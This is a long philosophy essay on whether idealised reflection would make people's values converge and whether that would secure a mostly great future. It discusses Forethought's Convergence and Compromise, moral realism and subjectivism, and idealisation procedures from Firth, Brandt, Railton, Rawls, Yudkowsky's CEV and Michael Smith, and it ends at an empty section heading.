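# Would idealised reflection make people's values converge, and would that be enough for a good future?

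## What does the question mean?

Idealised reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person revises their values with full information, consistent reasoning and as much time as they need. Their reflective values are the ones they would hold at the end. Convergence means that different people's reflective values turn out the same, or nearly so. Philosophers have long argued over whether to expect it. The question now matters in practice too, because some people who think about the very long-run future are more or less relying on convergence to make that future good. The main recent treatment is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a mostly sceptical essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought.

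Suppose two people disagree about what a good life is. Ruth is a hedonist, so she thinks a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Omar thinks that knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty make a life better even where they add nothing to how it feels. Their disagreement hardly matters at present, because both would suggest money, schooling and medicine for a poor family. It could matter more if they had all the facts, a thousand years to think and much better technology. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no real autonomy and never grow. Ruth may think a galaxy full of them would be wonderful, while Omar may think it would be a waste.

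They already know everything about the machines and describe them accurately, so more information about the machines wouldn't make them agree. They might agree if one of them found a mistake in their own reasoning. Omar, for example, might discover that he only ever valued friendship because it made people happy. They might agree if there is a truth about what is good that anyone who thinks for long enough discovers, or if, being human, they share deeper preferences that a thousand years of reflection would reveal. Or nothing might make them agree, and each might only get better at expressing the values they started with.

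Philosophers who believe in moral truth are split on the sources of moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes some who think that people mostly share basic principles and disagree about non-moral facts, and others who think that people sometimes disagree about the basic principles themselves. If the first group is right about most disputes, full information would settle many of them. Ruth and Omar's disagreement seems to fit the second group's view.

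### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that reflection would bring everyone together may have any of these in mind, and often has all of them:

- People would come to believe the same things about what is valuable.
- They would come to want the same things.
- What they agreed on would be right.
- The future would then be mostly great.

It's easy to slide down this list without noticing. Each claim can hold while the next one fails.

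Suppose the thousand years convince Ruth and Omar that they ought to give most of their money to strangers. Plenty of people believe something like that today and keep the money. "Externalists" about moral judgement take such people at their word, because they think you can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and be no more averse to doing it. "Internalists" think that moral belief is motivating by its nature, so someone who remains wholly unmoved doesn't really believe it. On that view, shared moral beliefs would seem to bring shared motivation, but as Forethought points out, this gives people a reason to avoid forming the beliefs, much as some of us would rather not sit through a lecture on what we owe to charity. People can also agree completely about what is good and still have conflicting wants, as when two people both want the last seat in a lifeboat.

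Agreeing on values doesn't make them right. Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism* that we can't make an action right by agreeing that it is right, any more than we could make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. For most of recorded history people lived with slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and MacAskill notes that the wrongness of this was often not obvious even to the victims. A defender of convergence will point out that those societies had not been through anything like idealised reflection. But then the quality of the reflection is what supports the claim that the values are right, and the agreement by itself adds little.

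Finally, people could agree on what would be best, be right about it, and want to act on it, but still get a poor future. For example, earlier generations might have committed the available resources under arrangements that nobody can now undo. Forethought calls obstacles of this kind "blockers". They include early lock-in, as in this example, extinction, and competition between groups that determines what happens without anyone really choosing it.

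"Mostly great" has a technical meaning that is more demanding than it sounds. MacAskill defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly great future has at least 50%.

A mostly great future is one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. On this scale, near-term extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future as 1. A given future is worth *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. A mostly great future is therefore at least as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A peaceful, rich and happy world might or might not meet that standard, depending on how specific a future has to be to come close to the best. The scale measures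 which outcome is better, and a person can rank the coin flip higher while thinking it would be monstrous to take it on everyone's behalf. Some reasonable moral views don't permit this sort of arithmetic, and the definition doesn't apply to them.

### Right according to what?

Whether Ruth and Omar could agree and both be wrong depends on what there is to be right about.

Moral realism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's minimal version, is the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. The stronger version, which MacAskill uses, adds that facts about value don't depend on what anyone thinks. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the difference with a diamond. The diamond would still be made of carbon if we all believed otherwise, and strong realists think goodness is independent of belief in the same way. It may also be a fact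 that the diamond is worth $1000, but it would be worth less if everyone came to think so.

Anti-realists deny this, and they do so in quite different ways:

- Noncognitivists think that moral judgements aren't trying to state truths. On A. J. Ayer's account, to say that stealing money is wrong is roughly to say "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice.
- Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at the truth and always miss, which is what an atheist usually thinks about claims that God loves you.
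- Non-objectivists think that there are moral facts and that they are like the price of the diamond.

Subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on someone's attitudes, belongs with the non-objectivists, and it is the form of anti-realism that matters most for convergence. On the simplest kind, one outcome is better than another just if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated kind, it is better if an idealised version of you would prefer it, which raises the problem of how to do the idealising. (The labels are messy. Philosophers who work on this often keep "subjectivism" for the narrower thesis that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and some of them count subjectivism as a weak form of realism.)

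These views differ on what makes an agreement accurate. For a realist, Ruth and Omar could reflect sincerely for a thousand years, agree, and still be mistaken. For the simple subjectivist, accurate convergence would mean that everybody else comes to share your current preferences. Each person's preferences include a strong preference that they in particular should not starve, so this can't happen for everybody at once. For the sophisticated subjectivist, what is right by Ruth's lights is whatever her idealised self would prefer. If her idealised self and Omar's wanted the same things, their agreement could not be mistaken, so the remaining question is whether they would agree.

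MacAskill offers a translation that lets moral realists and anti-realists take part in the same discussion. Where a realist says "the correct moral view", an anti-realist can read "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". This works reasonably well, as long as one remembers that "I" refers to the speaker. A realist who hopes for accurate convergence hopes that people will find the truth, whereas a subjectivist with the same hope wants other people to come to share the preferences she would have after ideal reflection.

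Moral realism doesn't guarantee that people's values would converge, and convergence is possible without it. There could be a moral truth that nobody reaches by reflection, or there could be no moral truth but a psychology so widely shared that everyone arrives at the same values. Forethought thinks convergence of the right kind is more likely if realism is true, but far from assured, because the truth might be so alien that people who learned it would not care to act on it. If subjectivism is true, motivation is much less of a problem, since what is good for you to aim at is never very far from what you already wanted, but it is hard to reach agreement with other people.

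### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

A person can want to do what is best in two ways, and only one of them makes her follow reflection wherever it leads. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to help the poor and believes that doing so is best. If she would not be inclined to change course on learning that something else was better, she is motivated to do good *de re* ("of the thing itself"). If she wants to help the poor because she thinks it is best, and would switch if she turned out to be wrong, she is motivated at least partly by the good *de dicto* ("of what is said"), which means she pursues whatever is in fact best as an aim in itself. Similarly, suppose Bob asks to speak to the manager. If he asks because the manager is his friend, only that person will do. If he has a complaint, he wants whoever holds the job, and he may go and find out who that is.

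The distinction matters because of what each Alice does with the results of a thousand years' thought. The Alice who cares about the good de dicto has a reason to start reflecting and a reason to act on what she finds. The other Alice can hear that her reflective self has come to favour something else, find this mildly interesting, and go on helping the poor. (Many people would think better of her for it. Academic philosophers have often objected that caring about the good de dicto is "fetishistic", since a decent person helps a friend for the friend's sake and not because helping is optimal. MacAskill grants that the idea has a bad reputation and replies that if great futures are a narrow target, it would be a coincidence to hit one with nobody aiming at it.)

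This motivation is part of the essay's central term, WAM-convergence, which stands for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate understanding of what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to promote it de dicto. "Reasonably good conditions" means that none of the blockers occurs. People needn't start out caring about the good de dicto, because they might acquire the motive while reflecting. Since the definition covers only people with power, a world could have WAM-convergence while most of its inhabitants still disagreed.

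WAM-convergence therefore combines the first three of the four claims. The essay then assumes the fourth, that a mostly great future follows if WAM-convergence holds.

### Three scenarios, and who holds power

How far would convergence reach? Forethought distinguishes three scenarios, all of them concerning convergence that is both accurate and motivating, and all assuming good conditions:

- There is almost no convergence between any beings that have different preferences.
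- Humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with humans.
- Convergence is broad, and takes in a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs alike.

You can use this list without a view about moral realism. You only need to predict how similar two beings must be at the start to reach the same values after idealised reflection. The human-only scenario also has narrower versions, in which convergence extends only to my compatriots, the followers of my religion, or people sufficiently like me.

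Human-only convergence is a common view, but Forethought thinks it is the weakest of the three. If only a very narrow range of futures would be great, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone's reflection there. Something about the world itself would have to do so, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or experiences whose goodness is evident to whoever has them. But those should also persuade AIs and aliens, so we should expect either very little convergence or a great deal.

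I find this persuasive only as far as the narrow target goes, 

a sceptic might reply, and if rough agreement is enough for a great future then ordinary human preferences may supply it. The step from "a pull exists" to "it works on everyone" is also open to doubt. If the pull comes from having certain experiences, it will miss any being that can't have them, and nobody knows which AIs or aliens those would be.

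The question is important because, if convergence is likely, it matters much less who holds power. Under the right conditions, even a global dictator would then work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. Forethought reports that "a surprising number of readers" of earlier drafts held this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, add that these readers include people with quite anti-realist views, who see a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the world.

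The dictator inference holds only if all four claims are true of one particular person, who must also choose to reflect and then choose to follow the result. Even if most people would converge, a dictator might not, because dictators are not a random sample of people. A commenter on the summary remarked that those who seek power probably have worse values on average. Anti-realists who accept the inference have an additional problem, because on their view there is no moral truth to guide the dictator's reflection. They seem to need human reflective values to coincide for some other reason, which is the human-only scenario again.

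If there is almost no convergence, by contrast, nearly everything you value would depend on how much power people with your exact values hold. That looks like an argument for grabbing as much power as you can. Forethought argues against this with an illustrative calculation. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you held all of it. If a career of power-seeking multiplied your share by a hundred, the future would still be worth only about a millionth of that maximum.

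Now suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future will be worth 10% of its potential if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand gains the same one part in a million (0.00001 × 0.1), and according to the essay, a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better. So even someone unsure which scenario is real should act mostly as if convergence were broad. This comparison assumes that a millionth of the maximum is worth the same in both scenarios, but a person whose reflective values would differ between the two has no obvious reason to accept that. MacAskill's own values would probably make the stakes higher in the broad scenario, according to the essay.

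## How can a person's values be idealised, and is there one right way to do it?

Ruth and Omar can agree after a thousand years of reflection only if there is a fact about what each of them would value by then. In easy cases this looks safe to assume. Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. In each case the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the information seems to have improved it.

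Ruth and Omar have no facts of this kind left to learn about the happiness machines, so anyone who appeals to their idealised values must say what else happens during the thousand years. Philosophers have proposed several procedures, which differ in whose attitudes they start from, what they do with those attitudes, and what kind of result they produce.

### The main procedures

Roderick Firth (1952), in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", leaves out Ruth's own values. He imagines an observer who knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them vividly at once, has no personal stake and no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if every such observer would approve of it, so if two of them reacted differently to the happiness machines, building the machines would be neither right nor wrong. Firth limits the observer to nonmoral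 facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that readers have found versions of the idea in David Hume and Adam Smith.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts from a particular person's desires. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on a desire, and makes no errors of logic. A woman who wants to be a surgeon mainly because her parents admired surgeons might find that the wish fades when she does this. Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives this process. He wanted the process to rely only on facts and logic, not on value judgements.

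What a person would want if she were fully informed may not be what is good for her now, because informed people have different needs. The LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author, in a post comparing these theories, give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She ought to look up the session times, but her fully informed self has no wish to, since she already knows them. Peter Railton (1986) therefore has the informed self, free of errors in reasoning, consider the actual person's situation. What is good for the actual person is whatever her informed self would want her to want. However, Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self couldn't reasonably want her to want something she could only come to want irrationally. Its advice must therefore be limited to what it could reliably convey to her.

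David Lewis (1989) focuses on what people desire to desire. An addict may desire a drug while wishing that he didn't, and Lewis would say that the addict doesn't value it. To test whether something is a value, we imagine it as fully and accurately as we can and see whether we would then desire to desire it. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this test requires perfect powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. The test also leaves it partly open who "we" are.

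John Rawls (1971) describes a process in which you start with your considered judgements about cases and some general principles. Where they clash, you revise one or the other, and you continue until the principles and judgements all support each other. Rawls calls the result a "reflective equilibrium". For example, if Omar is drawn to the principle that more happiness is always better, but also judges that a galaxy of happiness machines would be a waste, he has to give up one of them.

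Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) as a goal for a very powerful AI. Unlike the other proposals, CEV combines the wishes of humanity as a whole into one set of goals for everybody. The AI would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and then act on those wishes where they cohere. Crazy88 and the co-author point out that extrapolating humanity may first require extrapolating individuals, at least in part, in which case CEV would also have whatever problems the individual procedures have.

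### Can one adviser compare every life?

In Railton's account, the informed version of Ruth has to know what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. Rosati (1995) calls this ideal a "birds-eye point of view" and argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that no person could occupy it.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains why comparing lives is different from comparing flavours of ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream leaves you with the same tastes you would have had after eating peach. But someone choosing between a life spent attending kindly to other people and a life spent refusing to notice them is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. A normal person has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality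 left with which to prefer one of them.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would get her information. If she tries the lives one after another, then after many first kisses she can't experience the next one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. If she instead forgets each life after living it and recovers all the memories at the end, she will judge each life from memory, with a point of view quite unlike the one she had while living it, and recovering the memories might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ruth to speak for her would.

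Sobel adds that the adviser's outlook will change over time, so the informed Ruth's advice one year may contradict her advice the next. She may also become so used to perfection that she thinks the actual Ruth would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury. Sobel thinks these problems arise because the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

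Rosati also doubts that the adviser's wishes would have authority over the person she advises. In Norlin's illustration, somebody who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis on Rosati's arguments, replies that a person's ideals about who to become are part of what motivates her now, so the procedure can take account of them. That helps someone who lacks empathy only if she wishes she had it.

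The best reply to the problem of comparing lives is to require less of idealisation. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine, and he notes that her argument doesn't affect theories on which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. No single version would need to live every life, so the amnesia problems disappear, and the voting handles the contradictory advice. The better-off-dead problem may remain. Crazy88 and the co-author also point out that CEV is a way of finding out what is good for people, not a definition of it, so rough accuracy might be enough.

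This seems right if the aim is advice that Ruth should take seriously. But it gives up the single standpoint, and somebody has to decide how much she learns, which versions of her get a vote (if most paths lead to madness, most of a random selection would be mad), and how to count the votes.

### Why should a subjectivist idealise at all?

David Enoch (2005), in "Why Idealize?", asks the more basic question of why subjectivists don't just use the desires people actually have. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Realists can think of desires as watches, so they have good reason to improve the conditions under which people form desires, since that should help the desires detect what is good.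 Subjectivists can't give the same reason, because they think that desires make things good.

The obvious reason to idealise people's desires is that a theory based on their actual desires gives wrong verdicts about what is good for them. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart, for example, although the marriage would make her miserable. Enoch thinks this reason is ad hoc, because someone who adjusts a theory until it gives the verdicts she wants seems to have got those verdicts from somewhere other than the theory. Subjectivists also tend to say that what is good for you must engage you and suit you, which Enoch takes as a reason to use your actual desires rather than idealised ones. He makes an exception for revisionary subjectivists, who admit that ordinary talk about value assumes realism and propose a replacement for that talk.

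Sobel's 2009 paper gives what is probably the best answer, which can be illustrated by a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers would cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the lingering taste of toothpaste, for example, doesn't spoil your opinion of the first one. They can design this test without any view about which flavour you ought to prefer, because they only want you to taste each flavour as it really is.

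On Sobel's view, idealisation does the same for lives. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. A subjectivist should want Henry Sidgwick's "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", which covers ordinary nonmoral facts about what an option would be like. Basing your good on these informed desires doesn't make it alien to you. As Sobel says, a person would be very odd if she refused to ask the locals where to eat on the grounds that the resulting desires would not be her own.

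I think this answers Enoch, 

a subjectivist might say, and as a defence of supplying information it does. It doesn't stretch to everything else on the usual list of improvements. A perfect forecast doesn't explain why the idealised person should be calm, or empathetic, or why she should prefer simple principles to complicated ones. Ruth and Omar could both have perfect forecasts of the happiness machines and still have all their disagreement in front of them.

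### One person, two endpoints

Suppose Omar uses Rawls's method to organise his views about well-being. He has ten considered judgements about particular cases and is equally confident in all of them. Hedonism has one basic principle and fits six of the judgements. A pluralist theory, on which pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty each matter in themselves, has four basic principles and fits nine. Omar wants a theory that is simple and fits his judgements, so he gives each theory one point for every judgement it fits and subtracts *w* points for every basic principle.

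Hedonism then scores 6 − *w* and pluralism scores 9 − 4*w*, so hedonism wins only if *w* is above 1. If *w* is 0.5, pluralism wins 7 to 5.5, and Omar still thinks that a galaxy of happiness machines would be a waste. If *w* is 2, hedonism wins 4 to 1, and Omar gives up the four judgements that don't fit it and wants the galaxy as much as Ruth does.

The numbers are invented, and people don't calculate scores when they reflect, but everyone who uses the method has to trade simplicity against fit. Omar can't work out what *w* should be from information about the machines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), who is sympathetic to subjectivism, asks why Omar should borrow the value that works in physics, where simple theories have a good record of being true. In physics, simplicity helps you find a truth that already exists, but on the subjectivist view there is no truth for Omar to find until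 he has finished reflecting.

The order of the arguments can have the same effect. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, part of a series on moral anti-realism, mentions a model in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they reach equilibrium. Omar might start at +1 on a scale where positive numbers favour pluralism. An argument that evolution explains away his feelings about friendship moves him down by 3. Imagining a lifetime in a pleasure simulator, which he would hate, moves him up by 3. Each time he settles on a view, he moves 2 points further in its direction.

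If he hears about evolution first, he drops to −2 and hardens to −4, and the simulator only brings him back to −1, so he ends as a hedonist. If he thinks about the simulator first, he rises to +4 and hardens to +6, and the argument from evolution leaves him at +3, still a pluralist. He hears the same two arguments in both cases and makes no identifiable mistake in either.

A more careful Omar could find out about this and correct for it. Gloor describes an ideal place to think, with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments, where you could watch copies of yourself read the same authors in different orders. This would be useful, but Omar would still have to decide what to do with sincere reports from two versions of himself. He could let the copies vote, but he would first have to choose a voting rule.

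With enough time and rechecking, every sensible procedure for idealising Omar's values might lead to the same set. Carlsmith grants that this could happen. He also thinks a good deal of indeterminacy would be tolerable, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Hardly any of Omar's possible idealised selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing those things would still be a mistake by his own standards.

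I'd expect this reply to work better for bricks than for galaxies, 

one might say on Omar's behalf. The selves who agree about the bricks may well disagree about the happiness machines, and if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, it's the second disagreement that counts.

So one person may have no single endpoint. Gloor calls such a person's values "under-defined", meaning that all the facts about her together don't determine a single set of values as hers. This makes convergence a problem even for one person. Suppose that half of Omar's possible reflections end in hedonism and half in pluralism, that the same is true of Ruth's, and that their outcomes are independent. Omar and Ruth will then agree half the time, which is as often as two independent runs of Omar's own reflection would agree.

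### Who picks the procedure?

A subjectivist would like to say that only one procedure is right. She can say this in two ways, and both are awkward.

If she holds that the procedure is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, then there is a fact about how Omar ought to weigh simplicity that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, even his own. That is very close to what she doubted when she rejected realism. If she finds it mysterious that pleasure could be good whatever anyone wants, she should find it at least as mysterious that *w* = 0.7 could be correct whatever anyone wants.

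Full information is the best candidate for an ingredient that needs no such fact behind it, because someone who has it has no facts left to learn. Carlsmith doubts that it settles much. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal to Carlsmith, though it mentions an analogy with abstract jazz. When asked whether the patterns are conscious, it says that the closest short answer is "no". The alternative is a world of happy puppies. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would want the mirrors if he went through the idealisation, but he would also become an egoist if he read a sufficiently persuasive novel. In either case, it isn't clear whether he would have learned something or only changed.

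The subjectivist can say instead that the right procedure for Omar is the one he chooses. If this means the Omar of today, he may be as torn about procedures as he is about friendship and pleasure. He might also pick a procedure that locks in his present beliefs before he has learned much, and on this view that choice couldn't be mistaken. We want to tell him that he wouldn't pick that procedure if he were better informed. But then his idealised self is choosing, and we need to know which procedure produced that self. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote under the best voting system.

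Requiring that the person a procedure produces endorse that procedure doesn't help much. If somebody brainwashed Omar into caring only about paperclips, the new Omar would probably be grateful. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of Omar should think about each step for a thousand years, it's unclear why a hundred copies shouldn't, or why others shouldn't check the copies' work.

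Carlsmith thinks these puzzles arise partly because subjectivists treat their idealised values as realists treat the truth, as something already out there for them to conform to, an attitude he calls passive. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and that you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do, but what you would do is try to do what you should. This is circular, so at some point you have to choose. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that led to it.

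Gloor agrees, and gives the fullest defence of choosing a procedure for oneself. For him a reflection procedure consists of an environment and a strategy. An open-minded strategy puts off forming convictions and learns as much as possible first, while a conservative one protects some convictions from the start. The open-minded strategy isn't necessarily better, because setting it up already requires you to decide whether to reflect alone or in company, whether to enhance your own mind, and how far to trust an adviser whose framing may sway you. Gloor argues that someone who can make those decisions can also decide that friendship matters, which many people have better grounds for judging than how to design virtual-reality experiments.

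Knowing that others would choose differently needn't make them doubt their own choice either. Gloor compares them to athletes who discover that "fitness" can mean a marathon runner's body or a sprinter's, and who train for one without thinking the other a mistake. He still recommends staying fairly open-minded, since past generations missed a great deal. He also thinks it is fine for people to leave their values under-defined if they understand that they are doing so.

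This account of how one person can reflect without realism is hard to fault, but it makes convergence less likely. Ruth might choose an open-minded procedure that puts a high value on simplicity, and Omar might choose a conservative one that protects friendship. They would then differ in their procedures as well as in the values they began with.

This dilemma is easier for realists, who can hold that one of Omar's two endpoints is wrong even if he can't tell which. Subjectivists who expect convergence need the procedures that different people would choose to lead to the same values, and some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, have argued that full rationality would ensure this.

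## Why might reflection lead different people to the same values?

People make a lot of mistakes, and this is the simplest reason to expect reflection to bring them together. Suppose Omar wants to keep euthanasia illegal because he thinks families would push elderly relatives into it, and Ruth wants to legalise it because she thinks they wouldn't. Good evidence about what families do might settle the matter. Forethought also uses euthanasia to show how a factual dispute can look like a moral one. The general argument is:

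1. Nearly all moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit once somebody pointed them out.
2. Idealised reflection removes both kinds of error.
3. So idealised reflection would remove nearly all moral disagreement.

Step 2 is true by definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, reports that virtually every prominent moral realist who has written about the problem explains many disagreements in this way. "Many" is much weaker than "nearly all", and Smyth thinks the explanation almost always fails for the disagreements that should worry a realist. He mentions Michel Foucault's account of a public torture and execution in the eighteenth century. The people who cheered could see and hear what was happening to the man, and it's hard to name a fact about his suffering that they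 had missed. They may have had false beliefs about God or deterrence, but anyone defending step 1 would have to show that those beliefs caused the cruelty and weren't just a convenient excuse for people who already enjoyed it.

Smyth also thinks that disagreement among actual people is no evidence either way about ideal reasoners, because we can't know what somebody who knew everything would believe. This seems too strong, because if a dispute clearly depends on one fact, we can make a decent guess about what would happen if both sides learned it. But it is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from today's disputes to what people would believe after a thousand years of thought.

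Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, distinguishes wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake. Two people who disagree about welfare policy because they expect different effects may well agree once they know the effects. Facts can also change what someone wants for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports might stop wanting to do them when he learns how much this frightens his family, but only because he already cares more about not frightening them. Hubin doubts that facts would resolve a conflict between people's most fundamental desires.

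Counting factual disagreements doesn't tell us much either, because the few that aren't factual may matter most. If 95 of Ruth and Omar's 100 disagreements are factual, their dispute over the happiness machines may still be among the other five, and a galaxy is at stake in that dispute. Correcting factual errors can also end agreement. Two people might both oppose euthanasia, one because she expects abuse and the other because he thinks life is sacred. If they learned that abuse is rare, they would stop agreeing.

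### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains a more ambitious argument, which would cover fundamental desires too. Smith's conceptual claim is that when we say there is a reason to do something, we presuppose that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. He also predicts that fully rational people would in fact converge. If the conceptual claim were true and the prediction false, nobody would have a reason to do anything.

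Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith doesn't require her to have any particular desire. Hubin and Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, both point out that he could easily have guaranteed convergence by refusing to call anyone with the wrong desires rational, but that this would have assumed what he needed to show.

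Rational people can have different tastes. Smith deals with this by counting a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that good wine at the local bar is a reason to go there *if you prefer wine*. Sobel shows that this approach requires more agreement than it seems to. He borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be, which makes his opposition an ideal.

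Fully rational people would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes, and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing well. Ruth and Omar don't seem close to such agreement. Ruth treats friendship as a taste, so she would see no loss in giving it up if she could be equally happy without it, but Omar would hate to become someone who could do without friends.

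Smith has two arguments for the conceptual claim. The first is that people argue about reasons, so they must be talking about the same thing, which they wouldn't be if "reason" meant "reason for me" when I use it and "reason for you" when you do. Sobel replies that two people can argue about whether their friend has a reason to leave her job, because there is a fact about what she would want if she deliberated properly. Smith's second argument is that without convergence our reasons would depend on whatever desires we happened to start with, which is arbitrary. Subjectivists accept that reasons depend on such desires and don't see it as a problem. Sobel thinks that liking chocolate more than vanilla is reason enough to order chocolate, and he can't take seriously the idea that he would have no reason to avoid pain if some other rational being had different desires.

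Sobel has the better of this exchange, and his position shows that one can believe in idealised values without believing in convergence. He defends idealisation, as his reply to Enoch showed, but he sees no good grounds for expecting everybody to want the same things. In any case, the conceptual claim couldn't make anyone's desires converge. For that we need the prediction, which Smith supports roughly as follows:

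1. Moral argument tends to produce agreement.
2. The best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that reason can discover.
3. So fully rational people would all arrive at those truths, and at the desires that go with them.

But moral argument can produce agreement in other ways. Sobel points out that much of the argument that led to agreement was factually or logically poor, was addressed to people badly placed to object, or took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Much of it also relied on religious authority. Smith, following Derek Parfit, hopes that the decline of religion will free people to reason better about morality, but the more past agreement depended on religion, the less we can infer from it about people who reason without religion.

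Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, adds that people can be won over by an attractive speaker or by the fear of standing out. In a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people watched a spot of light in a dark room and gave very different accounts of how it moved. When they had to describe the movement in front of a group, their accounts drew together. (The light wasn't moving.)

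To support the prediction, Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures started with very different views and came to agree because of good arguments. Sobel asks for a string of such cases and doesn't think Smith has provided one.

### Smith's second attempt

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his original argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, thinly disguised versions of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and brings his own beliefs and desires into equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two isn't ideal. To determine which one started from bad premises, we would have to know what is desirable,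 but we were relying on the convergence of ideal reasoners to tell us that.

In 1994 Smith said that people who fail to converge are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he couldn't explain either fault without assuming which conclusions were right. Gilbert Harman had raised a similar problem, using the example of a "successful criminal" who sees no reason to stop. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to Harman was inadequate, and notes that because Smith requires full agreement, even a few such people would refute his view.

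Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a standard built into them. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host. An agent acts on its beliefs about how to get what it wants, and Smith thinks the best agents are those that most reliably do what they have reason to do. An agent is less reliable if it might undo today's plans tomorrow, or if its neighbours want to thwart it. Smith concludes that ideal agents, whatever else they want, must want everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone who is using that ability (unless that person is interfering with others).

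This would be a remarkable result, since it would apply to every possible agent and assumes nothing about morality, but it seems open to two objections. First, Smith puts his ideal agents in a world where everybody else is ideal too, and a critic could say that having cooperative neighbours is good luck and doesn't make you a better agent. Second, a ruthless person could admit that he is a poor example of an agent and not mind, just as he wouldn't mind being a poor parasite. David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raised the second objection against earlier attempts to derive norms from agency. A defender can reply that nobody can opt out of being an agent, because deciding whether to care about being one is itself something an agent does.

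Even if the argument works, it supports only limited convergence. Ruth and Omar both want people to have these abilities and be free from interference, but they still disagree about what to do with the galaxy once everyone has both.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

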